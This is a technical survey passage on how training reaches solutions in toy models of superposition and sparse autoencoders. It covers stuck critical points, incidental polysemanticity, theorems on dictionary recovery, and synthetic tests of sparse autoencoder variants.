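In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out where training pauses in a network with six features and a code of size two. The loss has an exact formula in the limit of very sparse data, where every input has exactly one active feature, with a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They proved that regular polygons of feature vectors, with four to eight corners, are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Any leftover features have vectors of length zero.

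| Arrangement | Length of the vectors | Their biases | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.048 |

These losses assume that the dropped features have negative biases, so their outputs are always zero. With the best bias, 1/12, the pentagon's loss falls to 0.062. The square also has worse versions, in which one or more corners have biases so negative that their outputs are always zero too.

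Chen and colleagues then trained networks with mini-batch SGD on 1,000 samples, starting from a square with a little random noise added. They chose this start so that the runs would pass through high-loss plateaus early. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs moved from one plateau to another, and those ended at squares or pentagons. In a second experiment, 400 runs from more varied starts also spent most of their time on plateaus whose losses matched those of known critical points. Some runs moved from a square to a pentagon, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon.

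A dataset of 1,000 samples is large enough to support the hexagon. Chen and colleagues also sampled from the Bayesian posterior, which gives each possible setting of the weights a probability based on a prior and on how well it fits the data. The posterior doesn't depend on a training path, so the starting weights can't matter. It favoured pentagons for small samples and switched to hexagons between 600 and 700 samples.

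The theory predicts this switch by giving each arrangement a score of nL + λ log n plus a constant, where n here is the number of samples and L is the loss. The arrangement with the lowest score has the highest posterior probability. For these polygons, λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. The pentagon drops one feature, which leaves three parameters free, so its λ is 7, compared with 8.5 for the hexagon. The hexagon's lower loss outweighs its higher λ once n exceeds about 600. With 1,000 samples, the hexagon therefore has the higher posterior probability, but SGD started from a square doesn't reach it.

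### How a run gets stuck

Unlike a linear autoencoder, a ReLU autoencoder can have critical points from which no direction leads downhill, even though a better solution exists.

Suppose a run has reached the pentagon, and the sixth feature has a bias below −0.28 and a vector shorter than about 0.24. Its output is then zero for every input. When the sixth feature is active, the other five outputs are also zero, because its vector overlaps too little with theirs to overcome their biases. The gradient for the sixth vector and its bias is therefore zero on every input, so even mini-batch noise can't change them.

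A positive bias keeps the sixth output active, but the run remains stuck at the pentagon. At the best bias of 1/12, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies that lengthening the sixth vector from zero to a small length ℓ raises the loss by about 0.09ℓ² if the other five vectors stay in place. The sixth output would reproduce its own feature slightly better but pick up more interference from the other five. The hexagon is better only once the sixth vector is long and the others have moved to make room.

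Neubauer and Assis tested how the starting weights affect the solution in networks of the same size. For each of ten sparsity levels, they trained 200 networks from a noisy square and 200 from the hexagon that is best for very sparse data. They used the whole training set at every step, so there was no mini-batch noise. When the chance of a feature being active was about 0.04 or less, hexagons had the lowest loss, but runs that started from squares seldom reached them, mainly because some features started with a short vector and a strongly negative bias and never recovered. In a few extra runs, a step size ten times larger produced hexagons more often.

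Neubauer and Assis present their hexagon, which has vectors of length √2 and biases of −1, as the global minimum that Chen and colleagues left unclassified. However, the two studies use different data. Neubauer and Assis set every active feature to 1, and their hexagon reproduces any single such feature exactly. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula from Chen and colleagues gives this hexagon a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.048 for their own hexagon.

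### One feature per neuron, or many?

A worse polygon has a higher loss, so a researcher can recognise it by training enough networks. Solutions with nearly equal loss are harder to tell apart. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reports such solutions in networks whose hidden units have a ReLU. In these networks, individual neurons matter because rotating the code would change the output. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

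Their networks don't receive the features directly. A fixed random matrix first compresses 512 features, of which about eight are active at a time, into 64 numbers. A layer of usually 1,024 ReLU neurons and a linear output layer then perform one of three tasks:

- recover the 512 features,
- produce a different random compression of the same features,
- recover the absolute values of features that can be positive or negative.

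To classify a neuron, they activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

On the first task, networks trained at higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons but reached practically the same loss. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two, while at low rates most neurons responded to many features. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these solutions lie in separate basins, because networks would otherwise drift from one to the other after the loss levelled off.

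The starting biases had an even stronger effect. Monosemantic neurons ended training with moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all biases near −1. At that value no neuron fires, so the gradient is zero. They added weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved the biases toward zero until neurons began to fire. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. One likely reason is that a neuron with a strongly negative bias fires only when the features it happens to weight most are active, so it learns from those features first.

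Weight decay is an explicit penalty, but it was switched off for the second half of training, so it can't be holding the final weights in place. An L1 penalty on the activations, which adds up their absolute values, gave similar numbers of monosemantic neurons at a similar loss. The L1 penalty changes the loss, whereas the negative start only changes which minimum training reaches.

But the losses aren't always equal. In the first task, starting with negative biases gave a slightly lower loss when there were more neurons than features, and a slightly higher one with 256 to 512 neurons. In the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had clearly lower losses. Reaching them reliably required a higher learning rate or slower decay as well as negative starting biases. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that this task takes longer to learn, so fast decay removes the negative biases before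 the neurons have specialised.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that responded to most features. This group had 33 neurons when the compressed input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Together, the neurons computed an almost linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to its feature. Some polysemantic neurons are therefore useful and not an accident of the starting weights.

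### When two features share a neuron by chance

Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when every feature could have its own neuron. They call this incidental polysemanticity. The starting weights sometimes make one neuron the best match for two features, and training then strengthens both connections. This cause is separate from the usual explanation, which is that a network has more features than neurons.

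A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in a tied autoencoder with d features, n hidden units and no biases. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx), and n is at least d. Each training input has a single active feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty of strength λ on the code:

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ. Up to constant factors, gradient flow gives

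dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

The first term lengthens the vector toward unit length, the second pushes it away from vectors that point in similar directions, and the third shrinks every nonzero entry at the same rate.

To see how a feature settles on one unit, ignore the second term. An entry then grows in proportion to its size but shrinks at the fixed speed λ. Entries larger than

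θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As entries disappear, the length of the vector gets closer to one and θ rises, which eliminates more entries until only one is left. If m equal entries remain, each is about 1/√m, and θ is also about 1/√m. The threshold therefore stays close to the typical surviving entry throughout. The number of surviving entries falls as 1/(λt)², so each feature is down to a single unit after a time of about 1/λ. The winner is usually the unit with the largest starting weight.

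Two given features have the same strongest unit at the start with probability 1/n. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so we expect about d²/(2n) such collisions. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights:

- If the signs match, the features interfere. The pressure is strongest on the smaller weight, and at least one of the two features usually has to settle on another unit.
- If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes it. Nothing separates the features, and they go on sharing the unit.

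Half of the collisions have opposite signs, which leaves about d²/(4n) shared units. For 256 features, the formulas give the following numbers.

| Hidden units | Expected collisions | Expected shared units |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 hidden units. The number of polysemantic units fell in proportion to 1/n, as predicted, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. The prediction is partly heuristic, because the researchers have not proved that the largest starting weight stays largest once features interfere.

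Doubling the number of units only halves the number of shared ones, so avoiding sharing takes about d² units. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a similar result for random starting weights. With at least d² neurons, every feature very probably has its own neuron that starts out unusually well aligned with it.

### What the penalty does and what the start does

The L1 penalty makes each feature settle on a single unit. Without it, the code could again rotate freely. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that even perpendicular feature directions produce polysemantic neurons when rotated away from the neurons' axes. They therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by the responses of single neurons.

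Two features that share one unit with opposite signs have the same reconstruction error and the same penalty as two features on separate units, so the penalty doesn't favour sharing. The starting weights and the path of training determine which arrangement the autoencoder reaches, so the choice is an implicit bias in the strict sense.

Lecomte et al. name noise in the hidden units as another possible cause. Noise can replace the L1 penalty only if it affects the units' axes differently from other directions in the code. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every unit doesn't do this, because rotating the code leaves the noise's distribution unchanged.

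### Does sharing survive when features fire together?

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together in the training data. If the two features on a shared unit are both active, their contributions partly cancel and the reconstruction is wrong. The commenter predicted that features that fire independently would share far fewer units, and perhaps none if they fired often enough and training lasted long enough. Someone replied that the assumption is fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They thought an experiment would still be worthwhile, but the discussion doesn't report one.

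Co-occurrence does break the tie. For features with values uniform between 0 and 1, sharing a unit adds an average squared error of p²/3, as in the smallest example of the ReLU model. But the effect of this error may come too late to separate them. Once the L1 penalty has removed all the other weights, moving one of the two features slightly toward an unused unit raises the penalty in proportion to the size of the move but lowers the reconstruction error only in proportion to its square. The shared arrangement therefore remains a local minimum for any positive λ. The objection holds in this model only if co-occurrence separates the features before the penalty removes the other weights.

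Evidence from training without the penalty supports the commenter's prediction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the ReLU-output model of Elhage and colleagues with 20 independently firing features and a 20-dimensional code, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01 had dimensionalities between 0.1 and 0.9, which Bal counts as superposition. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero in all three runs at each setting.

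The apparent superposition therefore came from unfinished training. Bal explains that a rare feature receives a gradient less often because it appears in few training batches. Two features in opposite directions produce a gradient even less often, because the network makes an error only when both are active. At p = 0.01, any given pair is active together in one input in 10,000.

Jermyn and colleagues used no L1 penalty in their main runs, and about eight features fired at once. Many neurons were still polysemantic after the loss levelled off, even with twice as many neurons as features, so co-occurrence doesn't always remove polysemantic neurons. This isn't a direct test of incidental polysemanticity, however, because the network received a compressed input and these neurons typically responded to most of the features, not to two that happened to collide.

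### Learning many features in parallel

A bottleneck can also change how the loss falls during training. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* compares networks with and without a bottleneck on 1,024 features, where feature i fires with probability proportional to i^(−a). The target for feature i is its value multiplied by i^(−b), so a larger b makes rare features less important.

Without a bottleneck, the network is linear and learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to the feature's firing probability. By time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features. The remaining loss is the sum of i^(−a−2b) over all the others, which falls as t^(−α) with

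α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is only about 0.09, so doubling the training time reduces the loss by about 6%.

The networks with a bottleneck use a fixed random matrix to map the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions, and its transpose to map them back. Training changes only a square matrix between these two maps and the biases of the output ReLU. In the middle of training, α was close to 1 for all tested values of a and b, so doubling the training time roughly halved the part of the loss that training could still remove. The random matrix mixes common and rare features in every code dimension, so the network learns them all at a similar pace. Later, the loss levels off because the code is too narrow, while the network without a bottleneck keeps improving.

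The paper describes this as an acceleration of up to tenfold, but the factor of ten applies to the exponent, not to the time needed to reach a given loss. The network without a bottleneck also lacks biases and a ReLU, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code width. The paper's linear analysis gives some reasons for the parallel learning but doesn't explain why the exponent is 1, a value that appeared only with the ReLU and biases. Because the random directions are fixed, the result doesn't show how quickly a network would learn good directions itself.

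A smooth loss curve is hard to interpret because it could come from many small jumps (as Elhage and colleagues suspect), from learning features one after another, or from learning them all in parallel.

### How long to train, and how many times

A network can keep rearranging its features after the loss levels off. In some runs by Jermyn and colleagues, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after that point. This was clearest when some features were much rarer than others, probably because the network was still learning the rare ones, which hardly affect the loss. It is therefore safer to end training when the quantity of interest, such as the dimensionalities or the number of shared units, stops changing than when the loss does.

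The number of steps should also depend on the firing probability, p. The average gradient from a single feature is proportional to p, but the gradient that separates two features in opposite directions is proportional to p². Reducing p tenfold can therefore require up to 100 times as many steps of plain gradient descent, though optimisers that rescale the gradient may need fewer. Bal's setting with as many code dimensions as features is a useful control at each value of p, because any remaining overlap can't be due to having too few dimensions.

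Longer training doesn't help a run that is stuck at a pentagon with a dead output, so the number of runs matters too. If 10% of random starts lead to a certain solution, three runs all miss it 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. None of the 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from a square produced a hexagon, but that is compatible with a success rate of up to almost 10%.

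For a version of their model with five ReLU neurons in the hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level and showed the one with the lowest loss. This is a good way to find which arrangement has the lowest loss, but it discards the runs in which the starting weights led to a worse solution. Measuring the effect of the starting weights requires counting how often each outcome occurs. It also helps to start some runs from a known good solution, as Neubauer and Assis did, because random starts alone may miss it.

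## Can gradient descent recover the true features of sparse data?

Most of the ReLU-output networks above received each feature as a separate input coordinate, so the architecture already matched outputs to features. In the dictionary model, x = Ds + noise, the network receives only the mixture x. To recover the features, training has to align the weight vectors with the columns of D, and the input coordinates don't indicate the directions of those columns. Training can fail because of the objective, if other weights give an equally low loss, or because of the optimiser, if the true features have the lowest loss but training doesn't reach them.

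### Theorems that start close to the dictionary

Rangamani and colleagues study a tied autoencoder with hidden layer ReLU(Wx − ε). Each input combines at most k of the m unit-length columns of a dictionary D, with nonnegative coefficients. Their first theorem is that if every weight vector is close to its own column of D, a single pass through the encoder almost always activates exactly the units whose features are present.

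The bias ε makes this possible. A unit near one column also responds weakly to the others. If each weight vector lies within a distance δ of its column, and the inner product of any two columns is at most μ/√d, then k active features with an average coefficient of c cause average interference of at most ck(δ + μ/√d). Rangamani and colleagues set ε to twice this bound. That turns off the units whose features are absent and leaves the others active, provided the smallest nonzero coefficient isn't too small compared with the largest.

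Their second theorem shows that the expected gradient is nearly zero throughout a region around D. Each unit is active for only about k/m of the inputs, so its average gradient would be small anyway when m is large, but under the theorem it shrinks faster than k/m. The theorem requires both δ and the inner products between columns to be smaller than about 1/k². In an overcomplete dictionary, the largest inner product is usually at least about 1/√d, so k must be below roughly the fourth root of d. With 10,000 input dimensions, that allows about 10 active features.

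A nearly flat region doesn't necessarily attract gradient descent, so this theorem doesn't prove convergence. In simulations with one or two active features, the loss fell along random lines toward D, which suggests that D is a local minimum. With about five active features, the loss was flat around D, probably because the bias had switched off every unit.

Nguyen and colleagues do prove convergence. Each weight vector has to start within a small constant times 1/log d of its column. For d = 784, 1/log d is 0.15, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the small constant makes the requirement stricter still. The permitted number of active features depends on the type of code:

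- If the coefficients can be positive or negative and the encoder uses a hard threshold, k can be as large as d/log d.
- If the coefficients are nonnegative, k can be at most of order log² d, with either a ReLU or a hard threshold. The columns must also overlap less.

Under these conditions, each step more than halves the total squared distance between W and D, until only a small error remains. The proof assumes unlimited fresh data, a simplified gradient, and weight vectors that are rescaled to length one after every step.

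With a ReLU, the bias b must be negative to stop interference from activating the wrong units, but it also weakens the responses of the right ones. Suppose only one feature a is active at a time, with probability q, and the unit with weight vector w fires exactly when a is present. Write λ = ⟨w, a⟩. Without noise, the average update moves w in the direction

q[λa − (λ + b)²w].

If b is zero and λ is close to 1, this points almost directly from w to a. Nguyen and colleagues could not find a constant bias that makes their proof work with a ReLU. They start with b = −1/log d and shrink it by a constant factor at every step, slowly enough that it still keeps the wrong units inactive. In this one-feature case, the difficulty seems to lie in the proof, because with a moderate step size the new vector is a positive combination of w and a. After rescaling, it is therefore closer to a than w was,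 for any fixed bias that keeps the right units active. A hard threshold needs no bias, because it removes weak responses without weakening strong ones.

### Why a random start is different

Both proofs rely on each unit already being aligned with one feature and firing only when that feature is present. A random weight vector in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the closest of ten features, so it is nearly perpendicular to all of them and its activity mixes them. Rangamani and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can reach the region around D from such a start. The single neuron studied by Ghosh and colleagues does reach a feature from a random start, but only because each of its inputs is a single feature.

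Nguyen and colleagues tested two other initializations, random weights and the top principal components, on 10,000 noisy copies of ten random vectors in 784 dimensions. From each, they trained ten ReLU units for 50 full-batch steps. When the noise was low, both runs reached a low loss, but neither recovered the ten vectors.

The failure in this experiment probably came from training, which either got stuck or needed more than 50 steps, rather than from the objective. If ten features are perpendicular, the data have no noise and the biases have shrunk to zero, then ten weight vectors of length one can reach zero loss only by matching the features one to one. Random vectors in 784 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the true features should have a very low loss here too.

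*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* removes the need to initialize near the dictionary by changing the network and the training rule. The network is wide enough that each feature starts with a well-aligned unit, and the algorithm adjusts each unit's bias to keep its activity sparse without permanently switching it off. This procedure provably recovers all the features under the paper's data model. The theorem doesn't extend to ordinary gradient descent because the biases don't follow the gradient of the loss.

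### Sparse autoencoders

None of the losses in these theorems contains a term that rewards sparse codes. A sparse autoencoder adds such a term, or imposes a limit on activity. It computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

usually with more hidden units than input dimensions. The standard version uses a ReLU for f and minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the code. Researchers usually keep the decoder columns at length one, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. They read each column as an estimate of one feature direction.

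Other versions control activity in other ways:

- TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so k is only the average number per input.
- JumpReLU gives each unit a trainable threshold and outputs zero below it.
- Matryoshka autoencoders train a series of nested dictionaries together.

These explicit constraints make the codes sparse, but they don't guarantee that the decoder columns match the true features.

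### The right sparsity with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested these four versions on synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and activated an average of 20 per input, with coefficients near 1. Each autoencoder had 3,200 hidden units and a target of 20 active units, so its size and sparsity matched the data. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always outputting the mean. They measured recovery by each feature's cosine similarity with the closest decoder column.

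When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder column.

That much explained variance doesn't require the true features, because 3,200 random directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. For any input, the best-aligned of these directions has a cosine of about 0.34 with the input and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Searching 20 times in total, and subtracting the part explained each time, would leave about 9%. By this rough estimate, a random dictionary could explain about 90% of the variance with 20 active units, if the encoder could search for them one after another.

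An encoder that makes a single linear pass can't do such a search, and it also has trouble using the true dictionary. If each encoder row pointed along its true feature, the 20 active features would create interference with a standard deviation of about 0.5 at each of the other units. Dozens of units for inactive features would then respond more strongly than the unit for a typical active feature. The true features therefore have a smaller advantage over wrong ones than they would with an ideal encoder.

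Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the other objectives are lower at the wrong features than at the true ones. BatchTopK should be able to use the true dictionary at least as well as TopK, since the number of active features varies between inputs. If BatchTopK's loss is lower with the true dictionary than at the solution it found, the failure comes from the optimiser.

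In a second test, the firing probabilities ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. All four versions explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, so recovering about five times as many features barely improved reconstruction. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity here, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%, so TopK missed more than half of the features but very little of the activity.

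### Codes that are too dense

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a different failure. He trained the standard ReLU autoencoder, with a penalty on the absolute values of the code, on data built from 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions. About eight features were active at a time, with coefficients between 1 and 2. In some datasets he paired features so that a child feature could be active only when its parent was, which reduced the average number of active features to as few as four.

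He trained 200 networks, 20 for each of ten settings, with 200,000 full-batch steps of Adam. A run counted as a full recovery if every feature had its own decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.95. No run met this standard, and only 215 of the 51,200 features across all runs had such a column. The median cosine between a feature and its closest column ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the settings. It would be about 0.34 for 256 random columns in 64 dimensions, so training had turned the columns toward the features, but rarely far enough to reach 0.95.

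Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with a squared error at most about a thousandth of that from always outputting zero. But the codes were 10 to 28 times too dense, with roughly 75 to 120 units active per input.

In Plascencia's runs with the largest penalty, 45–48% of the units were active. A code this dense can reconstruct any input without using the features. For any 64 perpendicular directions, the network can have one unit for each direction and one for its opposite. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, each pair exactly reproduces the input's component along its direction. This solution needs only 128 units, half of them active at a time.

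He ruled out too few training steps and full-batch training as explanations for the failure at the setting with the best alignment. Doubling the number of steps changed the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Replacing full-batch training with batches of 4,096 samples gave 0.739 and made training about 64 times faster. He then used mini-batches to train 3,300 networks across all 165 settings of the planned experiment, and again none fully recovered the features. A third of these networks couldn't have recovered all 256 features because they had only 128 hidden units, but the others had enough.

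Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the data or the path of training is responsible. A rough calculation suggests that the objective is a large part of the problem. His loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the code, and his largest λ was 0.01. When eight features are active on average, the code values add up to about 12 for the true code and 27 for the code with opposite pairs. At λ = 0.01, the penalties are about 0.12 and 0.27, so the true code would have the lower loss if the encoder could compute it exactly.

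But no linear encoder can do this with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The interference bound from the ReLU-output model applies here too, so each active unit picks up noise from the other features with a standard deviation of at least about 0.46. If only the eight correct units are active, this noise adds about 0.8 to the loss, bringing the total to about 0.9, compared with 0.27 for the dense code. On this estimate, λ would have to be at least 0.05 for the sparse code to have the lower loss, which is five times the largest value Plascencia tested.

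The calculation compares only two candidates, and the trained networks probably reached a better solution than either. In the best setting with 256 units, about 23 features had a cosine above 0.90. The calculation doesn't show that a larger penalty would work, because alignment peaked at λ = 0.003 and was worse at 0.01. But it does explain why longer training and mini-batches didn't help, and why all the random starts for a given setting reached nearly the same loss.

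### Comparing the setups

The two experiments differ in more than the type of autoencoder.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 100 | 64 |
| True features | 3,200 | 256 |
| Features active per input | 20 | 4 to 8 |
| Control of activity | target of 20 active units | penalty on the sum of the code |
| Units active after training | about 20 | about 75 to 120 |
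| Cosine required for recovery | 0.8 | 0.95, with a separate column for each feature |

TopK succeeded on data with many more features per dimension, so crowding alone can't explain Plascencia's result. His stricter criterion can't explain it either, since few features reached even 0.90. The clearest difference is that TopK rules out dense codes, which a weak penalty allows. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK learned the wrong directions even with the right average number of active units.

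In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared several types of sparse autoencoder trained on inputs with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the true features and the matching decoder columns when all features fired equally often.

| True features | ReLU with penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
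| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

With 3,072 features, these data have four features per dimension, as Plascencia's do, and the ReLU autoencoder recovers nearly all of them. Its codes have about 67 active units, close to the true number of active features, so the penalty was strong enough to prevent dense solutions. This supports the view that Plascencia's penalties were too weak, although his data also had more active features relative to the number of dimensions.

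As the dictionary grows, TopK fails earlier than the ReLU autoencoder. With 12,288 features it scores 0.18, which is not far above what random directions would get. A strict limit on the number of active features for each input is therefore not a reliable way to find the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with partly frozen ones on activations from a language model, and found that the advantage of TopK did not carry over.

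### Is the encoder or the dictionary wrong?

Choi and colleagues also separated errors in the code from errors in the dictionary. They kept each trained decoder fixed, discarded the encoder's output and used FISTA to search for the best sparse code for each input. Each iteration of FISTA takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error and then shrinks the code entries toward zero.

With 3,072 features, a better code raised the ReLU autoencoder's explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89, and the correlation between learned and true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98. The dictionary was almost right, and most of the error came from the encoder. With 12,288 features, a better code raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the dictionary was wrong.

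The decoder learns from the encoder's codes, so poor codes during training may also lead it to learn the wrong dictionary. To test this, Choi and colleagues removed the encoder and computed each code with FISTA throughout training. They then adjusted the active coefficients to undo the shrinkage from the penalty, and discouraged dictionary columns that were active together from becoming too similar. This method recovered the dictionary and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, which included larger dictionaries and very unequal firing rates.

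The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, even where the standard autoencoders failed. But the experiment changes both how the network computes its codes and what it minimises, so it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect. Choi and colleagues note that an earlier method without a learned encoder did worse on larger dictionaries, so the other two changes may also be necessary.

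### When composed features have a lower loss

For some data, the true features don't minimise the L1 penalty, even with an ideal encoder. Suppose feature b appears only when feature a does, their directions are perpendicular, and both have coefficient 1. With separate units for a and b, the coefficients add up to 2 when both features are present. A single unit along (a + b)/√2 reconstructs the same input with a coefficient of √2 (about 1.41), and the network can keep another unit for inputs that contain a alone. The composed direction lowers the penalty without adding any error, so a network that learns it has been optimised correctly.

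Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that any optimum of this objective must satisfy. For two features, a and b, the condition concerns b's activity minus its mean, divided by its largest drop below the mean. The range of this quantity while a is off must include minus the cosine between the two features' directions. If the features fire independently and rarely, the range extends from −1 to well above 1, so every cosine is allowed. If b fires only when a does, the quantity is always −1 while a is off, and the condition would hold only if both features had the same direction.

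Dorrell also checked sparse autoencoders trained on real network activations. They satisfied the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed on less similar data, as expected if training had come close to an optimum of the objective. Odd features in such an autoencoder may therefore result from the objective rather than poor optimisation.

Plascencia paired features to produce this kind of merging, with each child firing only when its parent does. None of his networks had a column that merged two features, even when every feature belonged to a pair. Recovery failed just as completely without pairs, so composed features can't explain his result.

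It can be hard to say what the true features are, even in a small example with two colours and two shapes. The colours lie at opposite ends of a horizontal axis and the shapes at opposite ends of a vertical one. If every input combines one colour and one shape with equal strength, all the data lie on four diagonal rays. A unit for each diagonal gives a sparser code than separate units for colours and shapes, and sparse autoencoders trained on such data mostly learn directions close to the diagonals.

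It's debatable whether this is a failure, since nothing in the data distinguishes colours and shapes from the four combinations. Adding inputs with only a colour or only a shape provides that information and makes autoencoders find the separate features more often, but not reliably, even when three quarters of the inputs contain just one feature.

### What extreme sparsity guarantees

If only one feature is ever active at a time, composed features don't arise. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a recovery result for this limit, which Cui and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It holds under the following conditions:

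- The features are independent and nonnegative, have the same distribution, and are each zero with probability S, where S approaches 1.
- The autoencoder has tied weights, a sparse activation such as a ReLU, no biases and no penalty on the code.
- It has at least as many hidden units as there are features.
- No two columns of the dictionary have a positive inner product.

The true dictionary, with its units in any order and any extra units unused, then minimises the reconstruction loss because almost every nonzero input contains a single feature. The matching unit reproduces that input exactly, and every other unit receives a negative or zero input, which the ReLU turns into zero. If there are as many units as features, this solution is unique up to the order of the units.

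The condition on inner products is restrictive. At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can avoid positive inner products, so the theorem covers at most 128 features in 64 dimensions and 200 in 100. The data of Plascencia and of Korznikov and colleagues far exceed this limit. Even the pentagon from the ReLU-output model violates the condition, because neighbouring vectors have positive inner products. In their synthetic test, Cui and colleagues compressed 200 features into 20 dimensions, where at most 40 nonzero columns could satisfy the condition. As the data became sparser, each hidden unit responded to fewer features, which agrees with the theorem even though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

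Cui and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders generally can't recover features fully unless the features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features have values 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. But both sets of values produce the same input, so no encoder could tell them apart without further information.

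The weights in this example are the true dictionary and only the code is wrong, so the conclusion is about recovering the value of every feature, which is harder than finding the features' directions. The theorems also describe the minimum of the loss, not where gradient descent ends. Extreme sparsity is evidently not necessary for finding the directions, since TopK found 99.9% of them in data with 20 features active at once.

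## Do wide autoencoders stay close to their random start?

An autoencoder with many hidden units can lower its loss without aligning any of them with a feature. Suppose the output is a single number, (1/√n)Σaᵢwᵢ, where each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random and the n weights wᵢ start at values of around 1. Adding aᵢ/√n to each weight raises the output by 1. Each weight moves by 0.1 with 100 units, and by 0.01 with 10,000. These small changes add up because they all raise the output, whereas the starting contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. If the layer is wide enough, training is therefore lazy, meaning that each weight stays close to its starting value.

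### How wide is wide enough?

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2020), in *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU autoencoder without biases, x̂ = A·ReLU(Bx)/√(nd). (The same researchers proved the recovery theorem for weights that start near the dictionary.) The encoder's entries start as standard normal draws and the decoder's as random signs. There are N training inputs, each of length one. If n is large enough, full-batch gradient descent brings the training loss to zero exponentially fast, with probability at least 1 − δ. The following widths are sufficient, where C is an unspecified constant:

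- n ≥ C·N⁵d⁴Λ/(λ₀⁴δ³) if only the encoder trains,
- n ≥ C·NdΛ³/(λ₀⁴δ²) if both layers train.

Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the training inputs. It is small when the inputs point in many different directions. λ₀ measures how well random ReLU units distinguish the inputs, and it is zero if two inputs are identical.

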